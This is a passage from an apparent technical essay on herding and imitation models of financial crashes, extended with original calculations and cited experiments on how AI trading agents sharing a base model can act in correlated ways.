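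Michard and Bouchaud found a way to look for imitation in real populations. When a population changes its behaviour, the speed of change rises to a peak and then falls. If people decide independently, a peak half as wide should be twice as high. Near the critical point, it should be only about 1.6 times as high, because height varies as width to the power −2/3. They measured exponents between 0.62 and 0.71 in magnitude for falling birth rates in Europe, the spread of mobile phones, and the fading of applause at concerts. Some of the applause stopped all at once, as the model predicts for strong imitation.

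The results are much closer to 2/3 than to 1. But the test assumes that the outside push changed at the same speed in every country or concert hall, which is hard to check. Also, none of the examples is a financial market.

### From magnets to markets

With J and h fixed, the equation for m doesn't produce fat tails. Below the critical point, imitation widens the distribution of returns but leaves it close to normal. Above it, the distribution has two peaks, one for each possible majority. At the critical point, the distribution has a flat top and an excess kurtosis of about −0.8, so extreme returns are rarer than under a normal distribution with the same variance.

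Cont and Bouchaud made this objection to Orléan's 1995 model. Orléan interpreted the two-peaked case as a crash or a panic, which explains how a market could become one-sided but not why real returns have a single peak at zero and fat tails. Later models match real returns more closely by letting the pressures on traders change over time.

*Expectation bubbles in a spin model of markets* (Bornholdt, 2001) simulates 1,024 traders on a square grid who have two conflicting motives. They tend to copy their four neighbours, but the more one-sided the whole market becomes, the more every trader wants to change sides. Those in the majority hope to get in early on the next trend, and those in the minority want to stop missing the current one. The simulated market has long calm periods interrupted by bursts of turbulence. Over a wide range of settings, returns have fat tails and turbulent periods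 cluster together.

The model explains how turbulence can come and go without news and without anyone tuning the market to a critical point. Its fat tails are less convincing because Bornholdt treats m as the price rather than as excess demand. A return is then the relative change in m, which can be very large when m is close to zero, so this definition may produce some of the extreme returns. Giorgio (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Financial Markets Using the Ising Model*, ran a version with settings chosen to give a good simulation. The simulated returns had an excess kurtosis of 10.4, compared with 20.6 for daily S&P 500 returns from 1982 to 2022.

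In *Importance of Positive Feedbacks and Over-confidence in a Self-Fulfilling Ising Model*, Sornette and Zhou let the strength of imitation depend on experience. Their 2,500 agents weigh the expected choices of four neighbours, a piece of public news and their own private information. After each period, the agents check whether the price moved in the direction the news suggested.

In one version, agents who find that the news was right rely more on news and imitate less. Sornette and Zhou tried 480 combinations of settings, and none gave realistic returns. In the other version, agents wrongly credit the crowd when the news was right, and imitate more. At least 13 of 160 combinations then gave returns with fat tails that faded over longer periods, as in real markets. Turbulence also clustered, but in the example they examined closely, the clustering lasted only about a tenth as long as in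 real markets.

Sornette and Zhou conclude that overconfidence in the crowd is essential to clustered turbulence. Their simulations support this only for their own model, since Bornholdt obtained the same turbulence without overconfident agents. Their more useful result is that the strength of imitation, J, can rise and fall with events, so a market keeps returning to near its critical point. In their model, when J is high, the whole crowd tends to follow the news, h, even though each agent gives it little weight.

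Bouchaud uses the random-field model to explain how gradually worsening conditions can cause a sudden crash. The most cautious investors sell first. If imitation is weak, others follow one by one and the price slides. If it is strong, most investors hold on because others do, until one more piece of bad news sets off an avalanche of selling. Hysteresis then keeps confidence low until conditions are much better than they were when the crash began. Bouchaud also suggests that people look to the crowd more when they are uncertain, so uncertainty alone could push the strength of imitation, J, past its critical value.

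This is a plausible account of events such as the freeze in lending between banks after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, but nobody measured J or σ among those banks. In 2026 Bouchaud still wrote that the data contain "no smoking gun" for models of this kind. Traders also rarely observe m directly, and Bouchaud proposes that the price change can serve as a proxy for it. J would then include reactions to price as well as copying, and hiding traders' orders from one another would remove only the copying.

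Bouchaud (2024), in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, discusses a possible reason why a market would be near its critical point. He compares the market to a pile of sand that grows steeper with each added grain until a landslide flattens it. A market might likewise become more fragile in quiet times until a crash resets it. Averaged over many such cycles, avalanche sizes follow a power law without any tuning, with some extra avalanches that sweep the whole system. Bouchaud acknowledges that the analogy could be misleading.

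### Do prices warn of a crash?

Sornette and several co-authors go further and claim that crashes are critical points and that prices show signs of them in advance. In *Crashes as Critical Points*, Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette suppose that traders copy their neighbours in a network and that J slowly rises towards its critical value. As J rises, a large group can more easily start selling together, so the risk of an immediate crash grows faster and faster until a critical date.

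Investors who understand the risk of a crash will stay in the market only if the price rises fast enough to compensate them. If a crash would take 20% off the price and has a 5% chance of happening this month, the price must rise by about 1% over the month if no crash occurs. As the risk grows, the price must rise faster.

Many rising markets look like that, so the theory needs a more distinctive sign. In some networks, the response to a small push grows in waves as J nears its critical value. Johansen and colleagues build one such network from two linked traders. They replace the link with a diamond of four links, adding two traders, then replace each of those links with a diamond, and so on. Most traders end up with two neighbours, while a few have many.

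In a market with this structure, the price should oscillate as it rises, with the time between peaks shrinking by a constant ratio. If peaks come eight, four and two months before the critical date, the next should come one month before it. These oscillations are called log-periodic because their peaks are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of the time remaining. An analyst who recognised the pattern could work out the critical date.

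Johansen and colleagues report such patterns before the Wall Street crashes of 1929, 1962 and 1987 and the Hong Kong crash of 1997. They also argue that the largest crashes have a different cause from ordinary falls. They fitted an exponential curve to unbroken declines in the Dow Jones index from 1900 to 1994. A decline of 23.6% or more should happen about once in 18,000 years according to that curve, but three happened within a century.

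This second argument is weak. An exponential curve has a thinner tail than a power law, so it makes any very large fall look exceptional. One of the three declines also followed the outbreak of the First World War, news that reached every trader.

The oscillations are also open to doubt. The basic formula has seven adjustable constants and the extended version has nine, while a price record may contain only a few clear oscillations. Johansen and colleagues reply that the two extra constants are not arbitrary, because they come from the next term in the same mathematical expansion. But the theory didn't predict the oscillations independently of the data. *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?* (2017), a philosophical assessment, points out that the theory's proponents left the structure of the network open and inferred from the oscillations in past prices that it was roughly hierarchical.

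Other researchers' tests have given mixed results. James Feigenbaum and Peter Freund independently reported finding the pattern in the run-up to the crashes of 1929 and 1987. But in 1999 Laurent Laloux and colleagues, including Cont and Bouchaud, argued that the market fall of October 1997 didn't come at the time implied by the shrinking intervals. In 2001 Feigenbaum re-examined the years before the 1987 crash and found that the oscillations were not statistically significant without the final year of data.

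Sornette and Johansen replied that it makes no sense to test for a critical point after discarding the data closest to it. Their objection is reasonable, since the theory predicts the strongest signal at the end. But it also means that the evidence for 1987 depends heavily on a single year of prices.

Forecasts made in advance would be a better test, and Sornette and colleagues have made some. But a single missed forecast doesn't refute the theory, because its critical date is only the most likely time for a crash, which may come earlier or not at all. A fair test would need many dated forecasts and a count of the false alarms.

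Even a reliable warning sign would not show that imitation causes crashes. *Critical Crashes?*, a critique of the theory, notes that traders may act together because they rely on the same news services and newspapers. Johansen and colleagues had already rejected this explanation. If everyone decided to sell after reading the newspaper, they argue, someone should be able to identify the news responsible. Otherwise, everyone must have become irrational in the same way at the same moment, an assumption they call "distasteful".

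That objection is reasonable for a theory of human traders, but it is much weaker for copies of one base model, which may well make the same mistake at the same moment. The DeepSeek agents that all sold on an unsourced report did something very similar.

### Why βJ = 1 is not the same as c = 1

The cluster threshold of the Cont-Bouchaud model depends on the number of links between agents, while the critical point of the Ising model depends on how strongly agents influence each other relative to the noise in their choices. At c = 1, there are just enough links for a giant cluster to form. In the equation for m, every agent influences every other, so the whole market is connected however small J is. At βJ = 1, this influence becomes strong enough to overcome the noise.

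A random network with links of limited strength brings the two together. Let J now be the coupling along a single link. A small shift in one agent's average choice then shifts its neighbour's by tanh(βJ) times as much, and with c links per agent the critical point is

c × tanh(βJ) = 1

If each agent has two links on average (c = 2), tanh(βJ) must be 0.5 to reach the critical point. If linked agents always agree, tanh(βJ) equals 1 and the condition becomes c = 1, which is the Cont-Bouchaud threshold.

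The two models also predict different patterns in prices. In the Cont-Bouchaud model, extreme returns become far more common relative to ordinary ones as c approaches 1, whereas in the Ising model with h = 0, all returns become larger as βJ approaches 1 but the tails don't become fatter. When c is 10% above its threshold, about 18% of traders belong to a giant cluster, which makes a new decision each period and may switch from buying to selling. When βJ is 10% above its threshold, 75% of agents are on the same side, and in a large market they stay there for a very long time. Large price jumps in unrelated directions would therefore suggest clusters, while one-sided trading that continued long after the news had faded would suggest strong coupling.

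## A shared base model as a hub: what changes in the mathematics

In the Cont-Bouchaud model, links join random pairs of traders. Agents that run on the same base model can act alike without such links, because they all get their decisions from that model. Their network is a star with the base model as its hub, a structure that Cont and Bouchaud deliberately excluded.

To find out what the hub changes, we can keep their traders and their price rule but replace the random clusters with model families. The calculation is new working, not a published result, and it rests on three assumptions:

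- In each period, an agent buys one share with probability a, sells one with probability a, or waits.
- All agents in a family make the same choice.
- Different families choose independently.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Saurabh Kohli, 2026) proves a closely related result for investment-advice agents, allowing for partial agreement within and between families.

### The effective number of independent deciders

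Let s_k be the share of the N agents that belong to family k. When the family trades, it buys or sells s_k × N shares at once. Its choice (+1, −1 or 0) has variance 2a, so its orders have variance 2a(s_k N)². The families are independent, so their variances add:

variance of excess demand = 2aN² × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Now imagine M independent traders of equal size who together trade as many shares as the N agents. Each of them trades N/M shares at a time, and the variance of their excess demand is 2aN²/M. This matches the variance for the families when

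M = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

M is the effective number of independent deciders. It depends on each family's share of the agents but not on the total number of agents, so it stays the same if a million new customers join and the shares don't change.

Suppose 1,000 agents each trade in 10% of periods (2a = 0.1) and belong to families with 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the market. The squared market shares add up to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.365, so the agents are equivalent to about 1/0.365 ≈ 2.7 independent deciders. The variance of excess demand is 0.1 × 1,000² × 0.365 = 36,500, which gives a standard deviation of about 191 shares.

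| 1,000 agents, each trading in 10% of periods | Effective number of deciders | Standard deviation of excess demand (shares) | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1,000 | 10 | 0.007 |
| Four families | 2.7 | 191 | 3.7 |
| One family | 1 | 316 | 7 |

On average, 100 agents trade per period in each of the three markets. At a depth of 2,500 shares per dollar, the typical price move is 0.4 cents with independent agents, about 8 cents with four families and about 13 cents with one. Going from one family to four reduces the typical move by only about 40%, so most of the increase over independent agents remains.

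The typical imbalance also grows faster as the market grows if agents belong to families. With 100 times as many agents, it becomes 100 times as large if each family keeps a fixed share of the agents, but only 10 times as large if all agents are independent.

Economists call the sum of squared shares the Herfindahl index and usually use it to measure how concentrated an industry is. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) applies the same mathematics to whole economies. If the United States had a million equally sized firms, each with independent ups and downs of 12% a year, national output would vary by only about 0.012% a year. With the actual sizes of American firms, the figure is 0.63%, about 50 times as large. Gabaix points out that when Walmart doubles its number of supermarkets, its percentage ups and downs don't shrink, because the new stores are exposed to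 the same company-wide successes and mistakes as the old ones. Similarly, new agents on an existing base model are exposed to the same model-wide successes and mistakes as the agents already using it.

### Larger moves without a power-law tail

A single family produces only three outcomes: N shares bought, N shares sold, or no trade. Both the second and the fourth power of excess demand are zero when the family waits, so their averages are 2aN² and 2aN⁴. Dividing the fourth moment by the square of the variance and subtracting 3 gives

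excess kurtosis = 1/(2a) − 3

Excess kurtosis is 7 for a family that trades in 10% of periods and 97 for one that trades in 1%. It is negative for a family that trades in more than a third of periods. If a family trades in every period, excess kurtosis is −2, the lowest possible value, and the distribution has just two peaks, which is an extreme version of Orléan's result for strong imitation.

So a high excess kurtosis here means only that the family rarely trades. Its trades are all the same size, so a trade looks extreme only when most periods have none.

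With several families, excess kurtosis is (1/(2a) − 3) times the sum of the fourth powers of the family sizes, divided by the square of the sum of their squares. This gives the 3.7 in the table. But the price changes don't follow a power law. In the four-family market, the family of 500 agents trades as often as the family of 50, so an order for 500 shares is as common as an order for 50, whereas under the Cont-Bouchaud power law, clusters ten times as large are about 300 times rarer.

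The family's size also limits its orders, so the family of 500 can sell at most 500 shares in a period, which would lower the price by 20 cents. All four families could sell together, but if they choose independently this happens only once in 160,000 periods. The limit applies only to the family's own orders, and the final price change could be larger because other traders may react to the fall. The limit also scales with the agents' holdings, so if each agent sold 300 shares at once, it would be 300 times higher.

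A power law could return if there were a great many groups of very unequal sizes. Gabaix cites evidence that the sizes of American firms follow a power law with an exponent close to 1. There are only a few major base models, but thousands of companies could build trading apps on them, each with its own standard instructions, and the popularity of those apps might be just as unequal. If all of an app's agents made the same trade, and only one app traded at a time, returns would then have a tail exponent near 1. That is a much fatter tail than in real markets, where the exponent is about 3. The unequal popularity of the apps would cause this tail, rather than traders copying one another.

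### When copies only partly agree

Full agreement within a family is too strong an assumption, because agents on one base model can have different instructions, portfolios and random draws. Suppose instead that each agent's order has variance σ_r² and that the average correlation between two agents' orders is ρ. The variance of the total is the sum of N individual variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ_r² on average. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average order:

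σ_r² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

This is the earlier formula of Ross and colleagues in another form, and ρσ_r² is the floor however large N is. The effective number of independent deciders is N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ], which can't exceed 1/ρ. Full agreement within families is the special case where two agents have a correlation of 1 if they share a family and 0 otherwise. In a large market, ρ is then the chance that two randomly chosen agents share a family, which is the sum of the families' squared shares.

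In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli (2026) applies this formula to nine language models from seven developers that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. The task did not involve trading, so these numbers don't carry over to markets, but they show that the limit can be low even when the models come from different companies.

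*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that the same limit applies when each agent is simply right or wrong. Suppose each agent is right 80% of the time. With 1,000 independent agents, the proportion that is right typically varies by about one percentage point from one decision to the next. With a correlation of 0.3 between agents, it varies by about 22 points, and adding more agents barely reduces this, so a large part of the market is sometimes wrong at once.

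Random sampling doesn't do much to lower ρ. Suppose good and bad news are equally likely, and each agent trades with the news 77% of the time and against it otherwise. Given the news, the agents choose independently. But their average choice is +0.54 after good news and −0.54 after bad news, so across many news reports the correlation between two agents is 0.54², or 0.29. A million such agents amount to 3.4 independent deciders.

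An estimate of ρ depends on the range of situations in the test. A researcher who gave 1,000 agents the same headline repeatedly would find almost no correlation between their answers, because only the random draws would differ. The correlation appears only when the news varies.

ρ can also be low even when all the agents fail together on rare occasions. For example, 10,000 agents might each toss a separate coin to decide whether to buy or sell, except that once in 1,000 periods, on average, they all misread a report in the same way and sell. The average correlation is only 0.001, and the effective number of deciders is about 900. The typical price move is 13 cents, but in a joint failure the price falls by four dollars. Excess kurtosis is above 800, although the distribution still doesn't follow a power law and consists of a narrow bell curve and one isolated spike.

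For failures of this kind, the average loss in the worst cases is a better guide than the variance. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by Nagaraj and Lee (2026) of the US Federal Reserve, proves that this average also has a floor when agents share a model. Suppose a flaw in the model costs every agent 10% of its portfolio in 1% of periods. The average loss is 0.1% over all periods and 2% over the worst 5% of periods, and adding agents doesn't reduce the 2%. If the same losses struck agents independently, the average loss across a very large group would stay close to 0.1% even in its worst periods.

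### Three sources of correlation

The correlation ρ combines several influences, and Ross and colleagues separate them. They first remove the part of each agent's trading that responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, because that part pushes the price in the right direction. They then divide what remains into three parts:

- The family-shared part is the same for all agents on one base model and comes from the model's design and training.
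- The population-shared part is the same for all agents in the market, whichever model they use. It comes from their common circumstances, such as the news they all read.
- The individual part belongs to one agent alone.

Ross and colleagues assume that these parts are uncorrelated with one another and that one family's shared part is independent of another's. The variances of the three parts, V_fam, V_pop and V_ind, therefore add up to σ_r². The correlation between two agents is (V_fam + V_pop)/σ_r² if they belong to the same family and V_pop/σ_r² if they don't.

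Combining this with the family shares gives the variance of the average order:

V_pop + V_fam × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …) + V_ind/N

More agents reduce only the last term. More families, or more equal ones, reduce the middle term. Neither changes V_pop.

For illustration, let σ_r² be 1, with invented components of 0.3 family-shared, 0.2 population-shared and 0.5 individual. In a large market where every agent uses the same model, the variance of the average order is 0.5, equivalent to two independent deciders. With the four families from the earlier example, it is 0.31, or 3.2 deciders. With a huge number of small families, it would fall to the minimum of 0.2, or five deciders. Saurabh Kohli uses a similar formula to estimate that agents on today's consumer chatbots are equivalent to about two independent deciders.

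It can be hard to decide which part an influence belongs to. Overlapping training text can give all families the same bias, which the formula counts as population-shared, although Ross and colleagues describe that part as a matter of environment. Switching to another company's model wouldn't remove such a bias. Ross and colleagues also found that models from the same company were not significantly more correlated than models from different companies, which suggests that common biases could matter more than differences between families.

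Some of the population-shared part may also be easier to reduce than the formula suggests. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, most of it arose because all agents started with the same portfolio and so ran out of cash or shares at about the same time. Real owners hold different portfolios. But a false report that reaches every agent would increase V_pop when agreement is most dangerous.

### Is a model family just a giant cluster?

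One might object that this doesn't need a new model. When c is above 1, the Cont-Bouchaud model already has a giant cluster whose members all act together, and a large AI model family could be that cluster.

The equation for the giant cluster, S = 1 − exp(−cS), can be used to test this. For a cluster with 60% of the market, c must be −ln(0.4)/0.6, or about 1.53. With 1,000 traders and 2a = 0.1, the standard deviation of excess demand is then about 190 shares, almost the same as the 191 for the four model families. The objection is right to the extent that an investigator who looked only at the size of typical price moves couldn't tell the two markets apart.

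But the fat-tail results that made the Cont-Bouchaud model interesting no longer hold. Its formulas for variance and excess kurtosis are valid only for c below 1. At c = 1.53, the variance formula gives −190, which is impossible. The power law also disappears, because the traders outside the giant cluster form only small groups. In a market of 10,000 traders, the giant cluster would have about 6,000 members and the next largest only about 20.

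Nagaraj and Lee use the same equation to model a security breach spreading between AI agents, and they note that these other clusters grow only with the logarithm of the number of agents. Model families don't follow this pattern. According to figures Saurabh Kohli cites, the largest provider had 40% of business spending on AI models, and the next two had 27% and 21%. Random links would almost never produce three groups that large.

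The two structures also respond differently when connections break. Breaking a connection in the Cont-Bouchaud model means that two traders stop coordinating, while in a model family it means that one owner moves an agent to an independent way of deciding. The table starts with a group of 60% and removes connections at random.

| Connections removed | Largest group with random links | Largest group with a shared model |
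|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 34% | 48% |
| 35% | A few per cent at most | 39% |

Removing about a third of the random links brings c below 1, and the giant cluster breaks into small ones. A model family has no such critical point and shrinks only as fast as agents leave it. A regulator who treated the family as a giant cluster would therefore greatly overestimate the effect of a modest reduction in shared use.

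Clusters and model families also differ in how long they last. Cont and Bouchaud avoid constant crashes by assuming that the giant cluster soon breaks up, but a model family lasts as long as people use the base model, even if prices fall. If markets with large families are mostly calm, it must be because the agents seldom all receive an input that makes them trade the same way. The assumption that a family chooses at random in each period is therefore only a stand-in for the arrival of such inputs, and how often they arrive has to be estimated from evidence about news and the agents' responses.

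A real market would probably contain both clusters of people of many sizes and a few large model families. The closest existing simulation is by Stauffer and Sornette, who found a separate group of very large price changes above the power law. This group disappeared when they left out the largest cluster, and it rose further above the power law in larger simulated markets.

A model family might likewise show up as an unusually large number of price changes of about the same size. This pattern would be hard to see in real data, though, because market depth and the agents' holdings change from day to day, which would make the sizes vary more.

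## Private information: what herding theory assumes and what copies of a model have

The Cont-Bouchaud and Ising-type models assume that traders influence one another, but neither explains why a sensible trader would copy anyone. Economists' explanation is that other traders may know something. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that people who reason correctly can ignore their own evidence and copy those who acted before them. Their argument depends on private information, which is evidence about an asset's value that only one trader has. Copies of one base model that read the same news may have very little private information.

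### How a sensible trader comes to ignore evidence

Suppose a share is worth either 100 or 0, with equal probability, and anyone can trade it at a fixed price of 50. Traders decide one at a time. Each gets a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70% of the time, and sees what earlier traders did but not their signals. By Bayes' rule, a good signal multiplies the odds that the share is worth 100 by 7/3, and a bad signal multiplies them by 3/7, so a good signal and a bad signal cancel out. The traders' names below come from an example by Bikhchandani and Sharma.

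- Angela gets a good signal. The odds are now 7 to 3, so the share is worth 70 to her on average, and she buys.
- Bob also gets a good signal. He infers from Angela's purchase that hers was good too. The odds are 49 to 9, which makes the share worth about 84, and he buys.
- Claire gets a bad signal. She infers two good signals from the two purchases, and her own cancels one of them. The remaining good signal makes the share worth 70, so she buys, although her signal alone would have put its value at 30.

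(If Bob's signal had been bad, he would have valued the share at exactly 50. The example assumes that an undecided trader follows his or her own signal.)

David, who comes next, knows that Claire would have bought whatever her signal was, so he learns nothing from her purchase. He is in the same position she was in, so he buys too, as does everyone after him. Economists call this an informational cascade. A hundred traders can all buy because of Angela's and Bob's signals, while the other 98 signals go unused.

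With these numbers the crowd settles on the wrong choice about 16% of the time, compared with 30% for a trader who decides alone. But if all 100 traders pooled their signals, the majority would be wrong less than once in 50,000 cases. Copying barely helps when signals are weaker. Bikhchandani and Sharma calculate that if signals are right 55% of the time and undecided traders toss a coin, the cascade is wrong in 43.4% of cases, compared with 45% for someone who decides alone.

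Cascades are also arbitrary and fragile. With two good signals and two bad ones, everyone buys if the good ones arrive first, and nobody buys if the bad ones do. Because the traders know the cascade is based on little evidence, a small piece of public news can end it.

Private information can be an investor's own judgement of public data. Bikhchandani and Sharma point out that investors may all see the same economic figures, but must each judge whether the government has doctored them.

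### A moving price removes the simple cascade

In a stock market, Angela's purchase would raise the price. *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) showed that this can prevent the cascade. Suppose a dealer takes the other side of every trade and sets the price at the share's expected value given the trades so far. The price is 70 after Angela's purchase and about 84 after Bob's. Claire still values the share at 70, so she sells it for 84. Her sale reveals her bad signal, and the price drops back to 70.

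The same reasoning applies to every later trader. The price already reflects whatever the earlier trades revealed, so a trader's only advantage is their own signal. A good signal always puts the trader's valuation above the price, and a bad one always puts it below.

Herding can return if the price responds too weakly to orders. In Avery and Zemsky's second case, the dealer doesn't know whether anything has happened to the company. Informed traders do know, so they learn more from one another's trades than the dealer does. In a version Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino later used in the laboratory, informed traders think each earlier order had a 95% chance of coming from another informed trader, while the dealer puts the chance at 14%. Two purchases raise the price only from 50 to 58. Claire values the share at 69 despite her bad signal, so she buys.

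Avery and Zemsky found that this kind of herding need not distort prices, because prices reflect how little a trade reveals during a herd. Larger errors become possible when traders are also unsure how well informed the others are. Bikhchandani and Sharma explain that poorly informed traders may follow an early run of purchases because they mistakenly believe the buyers know something, which can cause a price bubble.

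### People in the laboratory

Experimenters can hand out private signals and check whether traders ignore them, which can't be done with trading records. Cipriani and Guarino, in *Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market* (2005), recruited 216 students for a market like the one in the example. Before trading, each student drew a chip from a bag in which 70% of the chips were the colour matching the share's true value. The student then announced to the room whether they would buy, sell or not trade.

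Consider the cases where purchases and sales differed by at least two and the student's signal went against the majority. With a fixed price, students ignored their signal and joined the majority in 52% of these cases. When the price moved with the orders, they did so in only 12%, as Avery and Zemsky's result would suggest. In a third version, students saw the current price but not the earlier trades, and 24% went against their signal. So watching others trade doesn't seem to explain the herding that remained when the price moved.

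The theory did less well in other respects. With a moving price, 42% of students in these cases chose not to trade, although their signal gave them a chance to profit. Others traded against both their own signal and the crowd, for instance by selling at a high price despite a good signal. This contrarian trading occurred in 19% of the cases where it was possible.

Cipriani and Guarino (2009) ran a similar experiment with 32 professionals from financial institutions in London. This time, all participants stated in advance what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. Anyone who gave the same answer for both was ignoring the signal. The professionals seldom herded when the price adjusted fully. They herded more when the dealer was unsure whether there was any news, but still less than the theory predicts.

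### Language models in the same market

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated the professionals' experiment with language models. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, all released in 2024 or early 2025, and ran four sessions per model, each with eight agents and eight rounds. In every round, each agent received the price, the list of earlier trades, and its own past decisions and reasons, and chose an action for each possible signal. The table shows how often people and models made each kind of decision, with the four models averaged.

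| Decision | People, price adjusts fully | Models, price adjusts fully | People, dealer unsure of news | Models, dealer unsure of news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Followed one signal, no trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Herded | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Traded against the crowd | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Never traded | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% |

Hansen and Lee used simulation to estimate the human figures for herding and contrarian trading, because the original results don't allow an exact breakdown. Cipriani and Guarino themselves report no contrarian trading in the second market.

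None of the four models herded in either market. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could make bubbles caused by herding less common. In the second market, however, herding would have been the most profitable choice in 37% of the models' decisions, and they missed every one of these opportunities. (People missed most of theirs too.)

The agents' stated reasons suggest why. In one session, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. A Claude 3.7 agent reasoned that a bad signal made the share worth 30 and chose to sell. Given the earlier trades, the share was worth 83 even with a bad signal, so the agent should have bought. In 63% of the explanations from the second market, the agent valued the share from the signal alone, and fewer than 10% mentioned earlier trades or the market's trend. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision, but these explanations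 fit the trades well.

Ignoring the earlier trades also accounts for most of the difference between the two markets. An agent that ignores them always values the share at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. In the second market the price seldom leaves that range, so the agent buys on a good signal and sells on a bad one, which looks rational. In the first market, one purchase raises the price to 70, where a good signal no longer offers a profit. A second raises it to 84, where the agent sells whatever its signal. The same habit produced the high score in the second market and the contrarian trades in the first. This is evidence that the models overlooked the earlier trades rather than weighing them and choosing not to follow them.

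Hansen and Lee report that agents can learn to herd when guided towards maximum profit, but only with very explicit guidance. Telling an agent that it was a rational decision-maker who should "use all available information to maximize payoff" changed little, as did making the experimental currency worthless or worth a million pounds a unit. They got agents to herd with a program that calculated from the earlier trades when herding would be profitable, then added a sentence to the prompt saying that it was optimal to follow the herd.

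With that sentence, agents herded in 47% of decisions in the second market, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units. The herding rate varied widely by model, from 75% for Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 to 40% for Claude 3.7 and zero for Nova Pro. The program had worked out what the crowd knew, and the agents that herded followed its advice rather than working this out themselves.

In another variation, Hansen and Lee changed the good signal from white to red and the bad signal from blue to green. The Claude 3.5 agents then got every decision backwards, selling on good news and buying on bad, while Claude 3.7 agents behaved much as before. The Claude 3.5 agents all misread the signals in the same way, even though they had private signals and did not copy one another.

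### Do copies have anything private to ignore?

The experiment seems to offer some reassurance about AI herding, but there is an argument that it doesn't address the situation people worry about:

1. In herding theory, traders herd when other people's actions lead them to set aside their own private information.
2. Copies of a base model that read the same news have no private information.
3. Therefore, when such copies make the same trade, they are not herding in this sense.

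Hansen and Lee's experiment can't test this argument, which is about agents with no private information. The experiment gives every agent a private signal and measures what the agent does with it. In *AI and Financial Stability*, a discussion of the experiment, Liu asks what would count as private information for an AI agent in the real world, given that almost everything it can read is public. Liu also wonders whether finance professionals who help train the models have simply taught them not to herd.

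Hansen and Lee acknowledge part of the problem. They say their definition of herding is narrower than the common worry about everyone using the same model, which they leave to other researchers. They also note that if traders use AI to judge whether news is good or bad, the signals themselves could become more alike.

The first premise holds for cascades. It also holds for the theory that fund managers discard their own signals and copy each other to protect their reputations, since being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong together. But people who simply like to conform can copy others without having any private information to discard. The links in the Cont-Bouchaud model and the coupling J in Ising-type models can also represent this kind of copying. The argument therefore rules out cascades among copies, but not every form of imitation.

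The second premise needs more qualification, because agents that share a base model can still differ in many ways. Only some of these differences carry information about what a share is worth.

| What differs between agents | Does it carry information about value? |
|---|---|
| Paid data | Yes, if it bears on the company's prospects and other agents lack it |
| Tools | Only if they find different evidence; a thousand agents with the same search tool may read the same pages |
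| Memory | Sometimes; a record of an earlier false alarm does, but a list of the agent's own trades does not |
| Owner's instructions | Rarely; "avoid risk" is a preference, but "my employer has just lost its biggest customer" is evidence |
| Holdings | No; an owner who needs cash may sell a share that is worth keeping |
| Random sampling | No; two copies that draw different answers have still seen the same evidence |

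Sampling gives copies no private information, though it is the easiest of these to mistake for it because it makes copies disagree. Polling a thousand copies shows how often the model sells after a headline, but adds no evidence about whether the headline is true. In Hansen and Lee's second market, the disagreement was also small. Agents followed their signals in 97% of decisions when the most probable answer was always selected, and in 88% at the most random setting tested.

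People and copies of a model differ most in how they interpret news. If 5,000 people read a report of an accounting investigation, each forms a private judgement of how credible it is, whereas 5,000 copies of a model all judge it using the same weights. The reversed colours show that copies can all make the same misreading.

So the second premise is close to true for ordinary customers' agents that use the same model and a standard news feed, and false for a fund whose agent has its own paid data. In a market with several model families, each family's interpretation could still act as a private signal that the others lack. One family might then follow another, but such a cascade could suppress only a handful of signals, and fewer if overlapping training leads the families to similar interpretations.

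Where the premises hold, the conclusion is mostly about why the copies agree. They can still crash a price together by acting on the same false report.

### How much the agreement of copies is worth

In an informational cascade, some of the evidence is hidden. The example has 98 traders with signals that nobody else can see, and many of those signals may be bad. Copies with no private information have no hidden evidence, so their agreement should be harder to break. A little bad news would be enough to make Claire act on her private doubts, but a copy has no such doubts and will keep selling until the news changes enough to alter the model's interpretation of it.

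Agreement among copies is also weak evidence about value. If eight buy orders arrive together from eight people with independent signals, each right 70% of the time, the share is worth 99.9. If the orders come from eight copies that read the same report, which is right 70% of the time, they contain only one signal, and the share is worth 70. A dealer who mistook the copies for independent traders would set the price far too high.

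Other traders could make the same mistake. A trader with a bad signal, as accurate as the one the copies share, should value the share at 50 after seeing the copies' orders, because the two signals cancel. If that trader mistook the orders for eight independent opinions, they would value it at 99.7. In Avery and Zemsky's theory, this kind of uncertainty about what other traders know can cause a bubble. So copies that cannot form a cascade among themselves might still start one among people or agents from other model families.

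The agents' habit of ignoring other traders' purchases cost them money in Hansen and Lee's market, but it would be useful here. If all the other buyers are copies that have read the same report, their purchases add no information to it, and an agent is right to ignore them. If the orders arrived one at a time, the first purchase would raise the price to 70 and the other seven copies would see no reason to buy. But if all eight decide before the price has moved, the increase comes too late to stop the other seven from buying.

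### Less to copy, but easier to tip

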